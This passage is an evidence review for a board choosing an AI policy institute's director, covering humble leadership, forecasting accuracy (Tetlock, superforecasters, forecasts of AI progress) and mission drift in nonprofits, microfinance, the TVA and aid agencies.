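Nearly all studies of humble leadership use the scale from *Expressed Humility in Organizations* or a closely related one. Followers usually rate how far their leader admits limits, credits others and is teachable.

Confident leaders can score high on humility. A surgeon who is the best in the hospital at one operation, and says so when a patient needs it, can still score high if she sends other cases to colleagues who are better at them. In *Leader expressed humility*, Silard, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that some critics of humble leadership confuse humility with self-deprecation or a lack of ambition.

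Humility also differs from self-skepticism, which means questioning the plan, because humility is mostly about how leaders see themselves. Openness to advice comes closest to self-skepticism, but it depends on someone else raising an objection, and staff who share the director's beliefs may never do so.

### Humble chief executives

In *Do Humble CEOs Matter?*, Ou, Waldman and Peterson proposed that top managers under a humble chief executive share more information, make more decisions together, and have a smaller pay gap with the chief executive. They expected this to make the firm more likely to develop new products while still making the most of its existing ones, and expected firms that do both to perform better. Data from 105 small and medium-sized American computer firms largely supported these predictions.

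Each firm's finance chief rated the chief executive on nine statements, such as whether they seek feedback even when it is critical. Human Resources Online reports that humility accounted for around 5% of return on assets. If that means 5% of the differences in return on assets between firms, the correlation is about 0.22, and the humbler of two chief executives would run the more profitable firm about 57% of the time. But finance chiefs know how their firms are doing and may rate the chief executive more favorably when profits are good. The researchers collected data at several points in time, which only partly solves this problem. A University of South Carolina summary also leaves open whether the findings would differ in larger, publicly traded firms.

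A chief executive's humility seems to affect what people expect of a listed company. *The case for humble expectations* (Petrenko, Aime and colleagues, 2019) found that firms with humbler chief executives did better on the stock market because financial analysts forecast lower earnings for them. This made the forecasts easier to beat, even without better performance. Fox Business' *Why humble CEOs make a better investment than their narcissistic counterparts* puts the possible gain in shareholder returns at 7% or more a year.

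Suppose two companies each earn $2.00 a share. Analysts had forecast $1.95 for the one with the humble leader and $2.05 for the other, so investors will be pleased with the first and disappointed with the second. A charity director who promises donors little could benefit in the same way, without the charity doing any more good.

### Effects on feelings and on results

Silard and colleagues combined 99 samples in a meta-analysis that included only studies using the Owens scale. The table shows some of the correlations they found with leader humility, corrected for measurement error.

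| Outcome | Correlation | Number of samples | Combined sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How followers feel* | | | |
| Trust in the leader | 0.61 | 9 | 2,342 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.50 | 3 | 864 |
| Intention to leave | −0.38 | 3 | 661 |
| Engagement with the job | 0.33 | 8 | 3,044 |
| *What happens* | | | |
| Team performance | 0.37 | 15 | 1,237 |
| Firm performance | 0.37 | 5 | 774 |
| Individual job performance | 0.29 | 11 | 2,938 |
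| Team creativity | 0.25 | 4 | 323 |
| Actually leaving | −0.13 | 2 | 861 |

Leaders' humility is more strongly linked to trust and satisfaction than to performance. Similarly, people with humble leaders are a good deal less likely to say they want to leave, but only slightly less likely to leave. Part of that gap may be statistical, since correlations with a yes-or-no event tend to be smaller, and both figures come from few samples.

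An earlier meta-analysis, *Humble leadership and its outcomes* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found much the same pattern. Across 53 studies of 16,534 people, humble leadership correlated with trust (0.62), job satisfaction (0.51) and task performance (0.33). It had no significant link with either leaving or wanting to leave.

The correlation of 0.37 with firm performance is higher than the 0.13 that Miao and colleagues found for overconfidence, but it comes from only five samples with very different results. Silard and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between 0.04 and 0.71 in the middle 80% of cases. Chandler, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 212 studies and concluded that humility improves the performance of followers and teams, but not that of organizations or of the leaders themselves. By contrast, LSE's summary of a review of 115 articles includes firms among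 the beneficiaries.

Differences in definition may explain part of the disagreement. Chandler and colleagues drew on research that treats humility as changeable behavior and research that treats it as a stable trait. Perhaps humble behavior helps a firm but a humble character alone does not. Or perhaps coworkers see more humility in the leaders of firms that are already doing well. Because the evidence includes so few samples of firms, a board should not count on humility to improve an organization's results.

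Most of the samples also come from Eastern countries. Silard and colleagues had only three samples from individualistic cultures, a group that includes the United States, for team and firm performance combined. The correlation in those samples was 0.20, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.53. So the evidence that humble leaders get better results is weak for a think tank in Washington.

### Do the ratings reflect what leaders do?

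Often the same followers rate both the leader and the outcome, so their general opinion of the boss can create a correlation between the two ratings. If how much followers like their boss has a correlation of 0.7 with both their ratings of the boss's humility and their own job satisfaction, then humility and satisfaction will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, even if nothing else connects them. This is almost exactly the figure in the table.

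Followers seem to have trouble telling one good quality in a leader from another. In the data Luo and colleagues used, humble leadership had correlations of about 0.8 with three other styles: inspiring people, putting followers' needs first and behaving ethically. Luo and colleagues suggest that followers may be judging whether they have a good boss more than what the boss does. Silard and colleagues found a lower correlation with the inspiring style (0.40), but one of 0.63 with "authentic" leadership, which combines self-awareness, openness and acting on one's own values. Once they allowed for authentic leadership, humility explained only another 2.3% of the variance in team and firm performance.

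Luo and colleagues found no significant difference in the link between leaders' humility and task performance when leaders rated the performance and when employees did. This is only partly reassuring, because humility includes appreciating other people's strengths, and humble leaders may simply give their staff higher marks. Counts of sales or mistakes would test the link better.

Success can also make humility easier to show. A director whose program has just won a large grant can joke about last year's mistakes, while one whose program is failing may be afraid to mention them. If so, colleagues would see less humility in leaders who have more mistakes to admit. A researcher quoted by the University at Buffalo (2026) points out that leaders may be less likely to reflect openly on a bad decision that caused a large loss if the company's culture makes that unsafe.

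External shocks help with this problem because they hit leaders regardless of their record. In *After Shocks*, Mele-Cormier and Cable (2025) studied 2,392 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Humble leaders gave employees more freedom in how they worked, and those employees performed better and were less likely to leave. The humble leaders may also have been better managers in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that humility made the difference.

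Another way to measure humility without relying on followers' opinions is to analyze what leaders say. In *CEO humility and corporate social irresponsibility*, Ou, Lu and colleagues (2024) used software to measure humility from transcripts of earnings calls. They covered 275 chief executives of 197 large American firms from 2002 to 2015. The results mostly supported their predictions that firms with humbler leaders would have fewer incidents of irresponsible conduct and be more likely to correct them.

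This may be the most useful finding for an organization that could do serious harm, since harm gave the skeptic the advantage over the driven leader in the earlier model. However, public incidents are fairly easy to recognize as mistakes, and a policy institute that spends ten years promoting a harmful law may never have an incident to correct. Executives also prepare for earnings calls, so their words may reflect good coaching.

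### Leaders who are both humble and narcissistic

Some leaders score high on both humility and narcissism, even though narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and little empathy. *Leader narcissism and follower outcomes* (Owens, Wallace and Waldman, 2015) surveyed leaders and their staff at a large health insurance organization. It measured narcissism by having leaders choose between pairs of statements such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am much like everybody else". According to BYU Marriott's *The Humble Narcissist*, followers of leaders high in both traits saw them as more effective and were more engaged in their own work.

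Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2017), in *CEO humility, narcissism and firm innovation*, predicted that chief executives who were both humble and narcissistic would be more likely to build an innovative culture and produce more innovation. Two studies, of 63 and 143 chief executives, supported this. They thought the combination might be especially natural in China, where philosophical tradition accepts paradox. W. P. Carey School's *Humble leaders build high-performing companies* (2014) describes earlier work that also surveyed 63 chief executives, along with about a thousand of their managers. This was probably the same group as in the smaller 2017 study, so the two should not count as separate evidence for the benefits of humility.

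These findings only indirectly weaken the idea that a board must choose between doubt and drive, because narcissism is not the same as drive. Someone can feel extraordinary and get little done. More direct evidence comes from a study by Rego and colleagues, cited by Silard and colleagues, which found that leaders who were both gritty and humble were better at getting employees to improvise. The finalist who wants to double the staff may therefore also be humble.

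Humility may be especially valuable in narcissistic leaders because it limits the damage they would otherwise do, but the findings do not mean that a board should look for narcissists. Owens told BYU News that the traits that help someone launch a startup can later derail that person if nothing tempers them, and that humility should complement a leader's usual strengths rather than replace them.

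In the same research, the narcissism scores came from the leaders' descriptions of themselves, and the humility scores came from their followers. A leader who privately feels extraordinary can evidently seem humble to the staff. According to BYU News, the researchers advise narcissists to admit mistakes, draw attention to other people's contributions and show that they can be taught. Following that advice might make a director much easier to work for without changing his or her confidence in the plan.

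### What humility can cost a leader

People tend to want leaders to be both warm and forceful. *The consequences of humility for leaders* (Zapata and Hayes-Jones, 2019) found that showing humility makes a leader seem warmer but less forceful, which cancels some of the benefit. The University of Notre Dame's *Humility is a double-edged sword for some leaders* reports that people saw leaders who showed humility as less competent, independent and influential.

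Whether humility makes a leader look less competent may depend on the leader's gender. In research described in Fuqua School of Business' *New Research*, participants read about a meeting and judged the leader's competence. They rated men who asked for help lower than men who did not, but asking made no difference to their ratings of women.

*The double-edged sword of leader humility* (2020) links humility to either more or less misconduct by subordinates, depending on how they explain their leader's humility. Misconduct is more likely when the explanation flatters them, for example when they take a boss's praise as proof that they are too important for the rules.

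Looking less competent probably hurts a leader more where success cannot be measured. The head of a software company who admits to doubts can still point to rising sales. The director of an AI governance institute has little except reputation to show donors and officials, and may learn to keep doubts private. So a director who seems certain in public may question their own judgment more than one who constantly talks about humility.

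### Outside business

There are few studies of humble leaders in nonprofits, schools and government. Luo and colleagues cite one study of physicians in public hospitals. Silard and colleagues included health care workers in their meta-analysis, along with people in finance, technology, manufacturing and hospitality, but did not report separate results for nonprofits or public agencies. They suggest that future research compare sectors.

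Humility's effects on how people work together probably carry over best to organizations that cannot measure their success, because these effects do not depend on anyone knowing whether the mission is succeeding. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between leader humility and "voice", meaning employees speaking up with suggestions and concerns. Chandler and colleagues found that shared decision-making was one of the two things leader humility predicted most strongly. Both matter more in these organizations, where internal dissent may be the only warning of a mistake.

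An objection helps only if the director weighs it well, and the humility scale does not measure that. Research on forecasters, whose predictions eventually turn out right or wrong, is a better test of whether open-minded people have better judgment.

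## Who judges well when feedback is late or missing?

Experience improves people's judgment only when they find out fairly soon whether they were right. The head of an organization that cannot measure its success rarely finds out, so many years in the job are weak evidence of good judgment about the organization's direction. Studies of forecasters offer some support for choosing a leader who stays open to being wrong. But the advantage of this openness is small, and most of the evidence concerns questions whose answers became known within months.

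### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying experts' intuitions, Kahneman showing how they fail and Klein how well they can work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust such intuitions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the person needs a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

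Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is absent or biased. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his record looked excellent because he was infecting them.

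A director can be misled in a similar way. Suppose she has run an AI policy institute for ten years on the theory that voluntary standards make companies more careful, and she judges each year's campaign by how donors react. She assumes they will praise 80% of the campaigns if the theory is right and 40% if it is wrong. In fact they will praise 80% either way, because they gave money to the institute believing the same theory. If she began 50% sure and donors praised eight of the ten campaigns, she would calculate from Bayes' rule that she should now be about 97% sure. She should still be 50% sure, because the donors were just as likely to praise the campaigns if the theory was wrong.

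She will have become better at some parts of the job, such as guessing which officials will return a call. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and think it causes overconfidence. Professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and little on long-term judgments, but they feel skilled at both. Feeling skilled is poor evidence of skill, because people's confidence often depends on whether their information fits together, even if the information is bad.

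People learn little from even clear outcomes if they can explain them all away. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers on the left and the right misjudge the rise of Gorbachev and the collapse of the Soviet Union, then rationalize their mistakes. Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*.

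### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock then tested such people's judgment. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts made some 28,000 predictions. For a typical question, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not.

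When the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). Years of experience made no significant difference to their accuracy, as one would expect in a wicked environment. How they thought made the largest difference. Tetlock called them hedgehogs if they applied one big idea everywhere, and foxes if they drew on many ideas and often said "however".

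*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the average scores from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better and the experts as a whole are at zero:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated statistical models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of recent trends | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Equal odds on every outcome | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the best models explained 47% on average. The models' lead over the foxes was therefore larger than the foxes' lead over the hedgehogs. An organization that cannot measure its success has no past results to build such a model from, so it has to rely on people.

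Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that they changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If Bayes' rule required a drop in confidence from 80% to 40%, the typical fox would fall to about 56% and the typical hedgehog to about 72%.

Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, which is a bad sign for a director whose one big idea is the organization's mission. Some replied that their theories would prove right in the long run, but the theories conflicted, so most had to be wrong. A director whose plan will take thirty years to show results can make the same defense, and nobody can check it.

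Hedgehogs look better as a group. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors canceled out. A funder who supports ten groups with ten different big ideas may benefit from this, but an organization led by one hedgehog does not.

Foxes can lose their advantage in accuracy when they consider many detailed scenarios. Tetlock had experts work through such scenarios to estimate the chance that Canada would break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the foxes' added up to 2.09, compared with an average of 1.58 for all the experts. Even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A self-skeptical director who takes every objection seriously could also overestimate the chances of many different outcomes.

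### What the forecasting tournaments found

An American intelligence research agency later ran a much larger test. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers who forecast world events over two years, on 199 questions chosen by the agency. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong).

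One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012. Suppose a forecaster put the chance that he would stay at 75%, and the chance that he would go at 25%. He stayed, so the forecaster's score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If he had gone, it would have been 1.125. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating doesn't help: someone who believes the chance is 75% can expect an average score of 0.375 by saying 75%, but 0.455 by saying 95%. Saying 50% every time doesn't help either, because it guarantees a score of 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. The volunteers averaged 0.30 across all questions.

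Before the tournament, they rated their agreement with seven statements that measure actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favoring one's existing beliefs and to recognize that one's judgment is fallible. This trait is closer to self-skepticism than colleague-rated humility is, though it is still self-reported. The table shows how strongly it and other measures correlated with accuracy.

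| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The correlation for open-mindedness is as small as the one between overconfidence and firm performance, and correcting for measurement error raises each only to about 0.13. The link may be stronger in the wider population, because the volunteers averaged 5.9 out of 7 for open-mindedness and none scored below 4. But open-mindedness was not a significant predictor in an analysis that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork.

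Open-minded people also updated their beliefs only slightly more often than others (a correlation of 0.05). So a board that wants self-skepticism needs to look for people who go back to a question and revise their beliefs, rather than people who merely agree that one should.

Updating forecasts takes effort, which suggests that drive can improve judgment too. Returning to the same question helped, but the number of questions people attempted did not predict accuracy. Much of the benefit of updating came from new information, though. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. A director who gets no news about whether the mission is succeeding has much less to update on.

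Mellers and colleagues assigned people to training and teams at random, so we can be fairly confident that both improved accuracy. The training taught forecasters to compare each case with similar past ones, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Teams of about 15 people shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning online. These results suggest that a leader's working conditions may matter at least as much as an open-minded temperament.

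For the rest of the two years, the 100 forecasters who did best on the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the 100 who did worst, so a forecasting record might help in choosing a leader. But the forecasters had constant feedback and answered an average of 121 questions each. A director might make five major strategic choices in a decade and never learn how any of them turned out.

### When a bold prediction comes true

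A famous correct prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang argue that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are so rare. People who overreact to a few signs predict them often, so they make up a large share of those who get one right.

Suppose a boom comes one year in ten. Eighty careful forecasters each predict a boom 5% of the time, and twenty reckless ones each predict it 40% of the time. When a boom comes, four careful forecasters and eight reckless ones will have predicted it. Two-thirds of the forecasters who now look brilliant are reckless, although reckless forecasters make up only a fifth of the whole group.

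Denrell and Fang found this pattern in laboratory experiments and in three years of forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict a sharp rise in inflation. Sohn credited his prediction to a visit to a manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two preceding periods.

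Because the *Journal* published every forecast, Denrell and Fang could count the misses as well as the hits. A charity founder known for one daring bet may have no such record, so a board could easily mistake luck for vision. One success is not enough to tell whether a bold forecaster is reckless.

### Forecasts over decades

Judgment could matter less over longer periods if nobody can see that far ahead. Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible because history depends on accidents, such as the fertilization of the particular eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Economists seem to underestimate the problem. A New York Fed analysis of professional forecasts from 1982 to 2022, described in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), found that forecasters were too sure of their predictions a year or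 two ahead.

Some slower changes are easier to predict. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Once the last answers could be checked in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

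*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up discussion of the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts. The score is the chance that a forecaster rated a country that went nuclear as likelier to do so than one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons were easy, such as judging Pakistan a likelier candidate than Iceland. The samples were also small, and forecasters had little time to think.

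The study shows that some people can predict the answers to some questions decades ahead. It does not show that self-skeptics are better at this, because it did not measure open-mindedness or whether people were foxes or hedgehogs. Older predictions are hard to use to test this because many were too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

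### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have done poorly at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most to AI safety groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

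One possible reason is the habit of starting from what usually happens. Long Now's summary of a talk by Tetlock gives the example of reasoning that Assad is a dictator and most dictators stay in office for a long time. This habit works well for predicting how long dictators will last but can fail when a technology improves unusually fast. A careful, self-skeptical director in 2022 might have planned for slower progress than a hedgehog convinced that AI was about to take off.

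The hedgehog's success would still be weak evidence of good judgment in general, for the reason Denrell and Fang give. Correct forecasts about three AI tests could also all come from one belief about the pace of progress, which makes them weaker evidence than correct forecasts about three unrelated events. Forecasters could soon see their mistake from benchmark scores, so a director willing to update could have corrected course by 2025.

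### From forecasting to leading

A director has to decide which questions matter as well as answer them. The tournaments did not test this skill, because forecasters answered questions that somebody else had chosen. Someone could accurately predict whether a law will pass without ever asking whether it would help.

Changing a forecast is also easier than changing a plan. A forecaster can move from 60% to 56% in a few seconds, but a director usually has to either keep a program or close it. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) found that people who updated in small steps were more accurate. A director can still revise an estimate often and change the program only when the estimate has moved a long way, which gives staff the stability they need in Bolton and colleagues' model.

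Doubt can also make a decision better but too late. Suppose a director is 60% sure of having chosen the right campaign, and six more months of thought would raise that to 70% but reduce the campaign's effect, good or bad, by a quarter. If the right campaign does 10 units of good and a wrong one does nothing, the expected value is 6 units for acting now and 5.25 for waiting. If a wrong campaign does 10 units of harm, it is 2 for acting now and 3 for waiting. Delay is therefore easier to justify for a campaign to change a country's AI laws, which could do harm, than for a training course that would at worst waste some money.

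## How do nonprofits and public agencies drift from their purpose, and does the leader's character matter?

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's activity away from its stated purpose, and it can happen even when the director has chosen a good direction. Most of its known causes are pressures on the organization, such as funders' wishes. There is little direct evidence about whether some kinds of leaders resist these pressures better than others.

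Drift is easy to miss because each step can be small. Suppose a charity that tutors poor children lets its funders redirect 5% of the remaining tutoring budget to their own priorities every year. After ten years, about 60% of the original tutoring budget is left (0.95^10). The charity's income may well grow in the meantime, because it is giving its funders what they want.

### Dependence on funders

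The economist Burton Weisbrod argued that nonprofits should avoid business ventures unrelated to their work, mainly because these could cause drift. Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, concluded that such ventures are only one of several causes, and not the most threatening. When a museum opens a café, its staff still know that the café is not part of the museum's mission. A large grant for a program slightly outside a charity's mission may be more dangerous, because the program looks like the charity's real work.

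Tremblay Boire (2014) explains drift with resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in 1978. An organization has power over another if it supplies something the other badly needs and cannot get elsewhere. The usual defense is to find more suppliers. A policy institute that gets 80% of its income from one foundation can hardly refuse that foundation anything, but if eight foundations give 10% each, refusing one puts only 10% at risk. Drive is useful here, because finding eight funders takes a lot of energy. Having eight funders helps less if they all want the same thing.

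Drift of this kind is hard to measure. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) examines how funding and ties to other organizations affect the services and clients that nonprofits name in their mission statements. But a charity can drift a long way without changing its statement, and one that rewrites it may have changed course deliberately.

### Have lenders to the poor drifted?

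Microfinance lenders, which make very small loans to very poor people, are the best-studied case because the size of a loan gives a rough idea of who is borrowing. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, warned that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. Others worried when a Bolivian nonprofit lender became a shareholder-owned bank in 1992, and again when a handful of people made $450 million from the stock market listing of the Mexican lender Compartamos.

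Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested whether microfinance lenders were drifting away from poorer borrowers, using data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Adjusted for local prices, the average loan was under $750 and the median was $332. The average did not rise over the period, even though income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas, which tends to reach poorer people, became more common. Fewer lenders favored women, but there was no sign of drift across the industry as a whole.

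A simplified version of their model shows how a lender can earn more without leaving the poor. Ignoring deposits and the risk of default,

average loan = (profit per client + running cost per client) / margin per dollar lent

Suppose a lender earns 20 cents on each dollar it lends, before the cost of serving the client. If that cost is $100 per client, the lender has to make loans of $500 to break even and $600 to earn a profit of $20. If it cuts the cost to $60, it can earn the same $20 on a loan of $400. Seeking higher profit therefore pushes a lender toward richer clients, who take larger loans, but greater efficiency lets it serve poorer ones.

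The data fit this model. Loans were larger where profit or cost per client was higher, and cost mattered more. A rise of one standard deviation in cost went with a rise of about 0.85 standard deviations in the average loan, compared with 0.54 for profit. (Mersland and Strøm describe these as rises of 85% and 54%, but they had standardized the variables, so standard deviations seem to be the right unit.)

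Average loan size is an imperfect measure. It rises if poor clients prosper and borrow more, and it can stay flat if a lender adds some richer clients and some poorer ones. The lenders had also sought a rating, mostly to attract outside money, so they may not be typical. Later cross-country research gives more support to Yunus's worry, since lenders that took a commercial approach reached more borrowers but made larger loans. Subsidy does not always favor the poor either. *The Microfinance Business Model* reports an average subsidy of $248 per borrower. The figure was substantially higher at commercial microfinance banks that made relatively large loans, while nongovernmental lenders generally relied less on subsidy.

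Leaders may affect drift mostly through their competence. A chief executive who controls costs well can afford to keep serving the poor, whatever their temperament. But the evidence comes from organizations that can measure both their costs and, roughly, whom they serve. An AI policy institute has no measure like loan size that would show its work moving away from its purpose.

### Concessions to powerful outsiders

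An organization may also change its work to satisfy people who could block it. The classic study is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and tried to develop a poor region of the American South. It had promised to work through local institutions, so it let the states' agricultural colleges run much of its farm program.

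Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing a powerful outside group into an organization's decisions to make the group less of a threat. But it also gave the colleges a say in what the TVA did. The TVA came to side with the colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers, against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. It also backed away from a plan to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

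Harcourt Morgan, one of the three directors who shared authority over the TVA, took charge of farming. He was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes him as having no lust for personal power, so ambition is unlikely to explain the concession. He believed in the colleges, so he probably did not see it as a concession. A director with firm convictions can lead an agency away from its purpose if those convictions match what a powerful group wants.

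Later historians have questioned parts of this account. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, gives more weight than Selznick did to open conflict and "ruthless domination". The bargain may also have been worth making if the colleges' support protected the TVA's dams and power lines. The agency gave up part of its farm policy but became the country's largest electric utility. A government institute that needs AI companies' permission to test their models may face a similar choice, but it will find it harder to tell what it has given up.

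### When countable work pushes out the rest

Drift can also start inside an organization, when it rewards the part of a job that it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers paid this way will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

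In the model, employees divide their effort among several tasks. They will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that point they don't mind which task they do. Suppose an analyst at a policy institute will happily work 40 hours a week. The analyst checks whether the institute's proposals would work and briefs officials, but only the briefings can be measured. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of a week's work be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each.

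| Pay | Hours checking | Hours briefing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, with an even split on request | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus for briefings, but the analyst still cares about checking | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Bonus for briefings, and the analyst follows the money | 0 | 50 | 0 |

With the bonus, the analyst works longer and gives at least twice as many briefings. The institute's annual report will look much better, but the work is worth no more than before and may be worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like the one in the last row, a fixed salary is better than any bonus that rises in proportion to the measured work.

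They also give a more general rule for when the two tasks compete less completely. If the employee does not mind risk, the best bonus is

value of an extra hour of measured work − (value of an extra hour of unmeasured work × hours of it displaced)

If an hour of briefing is worth 3, an hour of checking is worth 5, and each extra hour of briefing displaces 0.6 hours of checking, the best bonus for briefing is 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the institute should in theory pay analysts to give fewer briefings. But if talking to officials makes an analyst more eager to check the proposals, the bonus should be larger than 3.

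The same logic applies to directors. A board that rewards its director for growth in staff and income will get more of both, and a driven director may respond especially strongly to those rewards. A director who cares about the mission gives some protection, as in the second row, but has to work against the incentives.

### Staff judgment and targets in foreign aid

Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, partly tests this idea using a database of over 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries. Agency staff or evaluators had rated each project's success, and Honig put the ratings on a six-point scale. He also scored each agency's autonomy, based on how secure it was politically and how willing it was to give up control.

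Every agency did worse in unstable countries, but the drop was much larger for the less autonomous ones. For the least autonomous agency, the predicted rating was over half a point lower in a country about as unstable as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia, while for the most autonomous agency the difference was about 0.06. Honig's explanation is that field staff learn things that headquarters cannot. They might hear, for example, that the minister backing a project is about to lose his job, and start working with career officials instead. Staff who must meet fixed targets cannot use such knowledge and have little reason to gather it.

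Two projects in South Africa in the mid-2000s show how this can work. The American aid agency, USAID, and its British counterpart, DFID, both wanted to help town governments manage their money and services. USAID sent trainers for a day or less at a time and counted the people who attended, which one project member described as counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in town offices for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. Honig's interviews suggest that the training achieved very little, while the advisers had some success, though far from overwhelming.

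One agency's 4 may be another's 3, so Honig compared each agency only with itself, and the ratings cannot show which agency was best. With only nine agencies, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Biased ratings are a smaller worry, because the result held when he accounted for whether project staff, the agency's own evaluation unit or outsiders had done the rating.

*Letting the Driver Steer*, an earlier version of the research, found that autonomy helped more in fragile states and in areas where outsiders had trouble observing the outcome. The second result is one of the few findings that applies fairly directly to organizations that cannot measure their success, since instability is different from difficulty in observing outcomes. However, somebody could still rate these projects at the end. Where nobody can, staff may use their freedom badly for years, and Honig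 acknowledges that their judgment can be wrong or serve their own interests.

The research supports giving people who know the work the freedom to change it, but it does not show that the leader should have more conviction. IGC's *Choices, choices* asks whether aid agencies should choose their employees better instead of giving them more autonomy, but the two are complementary, because autonomy is more useful when employees have good judgment.

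### Survival, and a change of cause

Pfeffer and Salancik thought that organizations will change their goals whenever they must to survive. On this view, as Tremblay Boire explains, drift is normal. Survivorship bias may make it look more common than it is, because charities that refused every compromise and ran out of money seldom appear in the data.

An organization can also change its mission openly. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, to fight polio. In April 1955 the epidemiologist Thomas Francis, who led the evaluation of Jonas Salk's vaccine, announced that it worked. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in a Columbia University oral history that the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, then called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering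 it as a new cause. He eventually chose arthritis and birth defects. Lasker thought this choice was a great shame and did not know why he had changed his mind.

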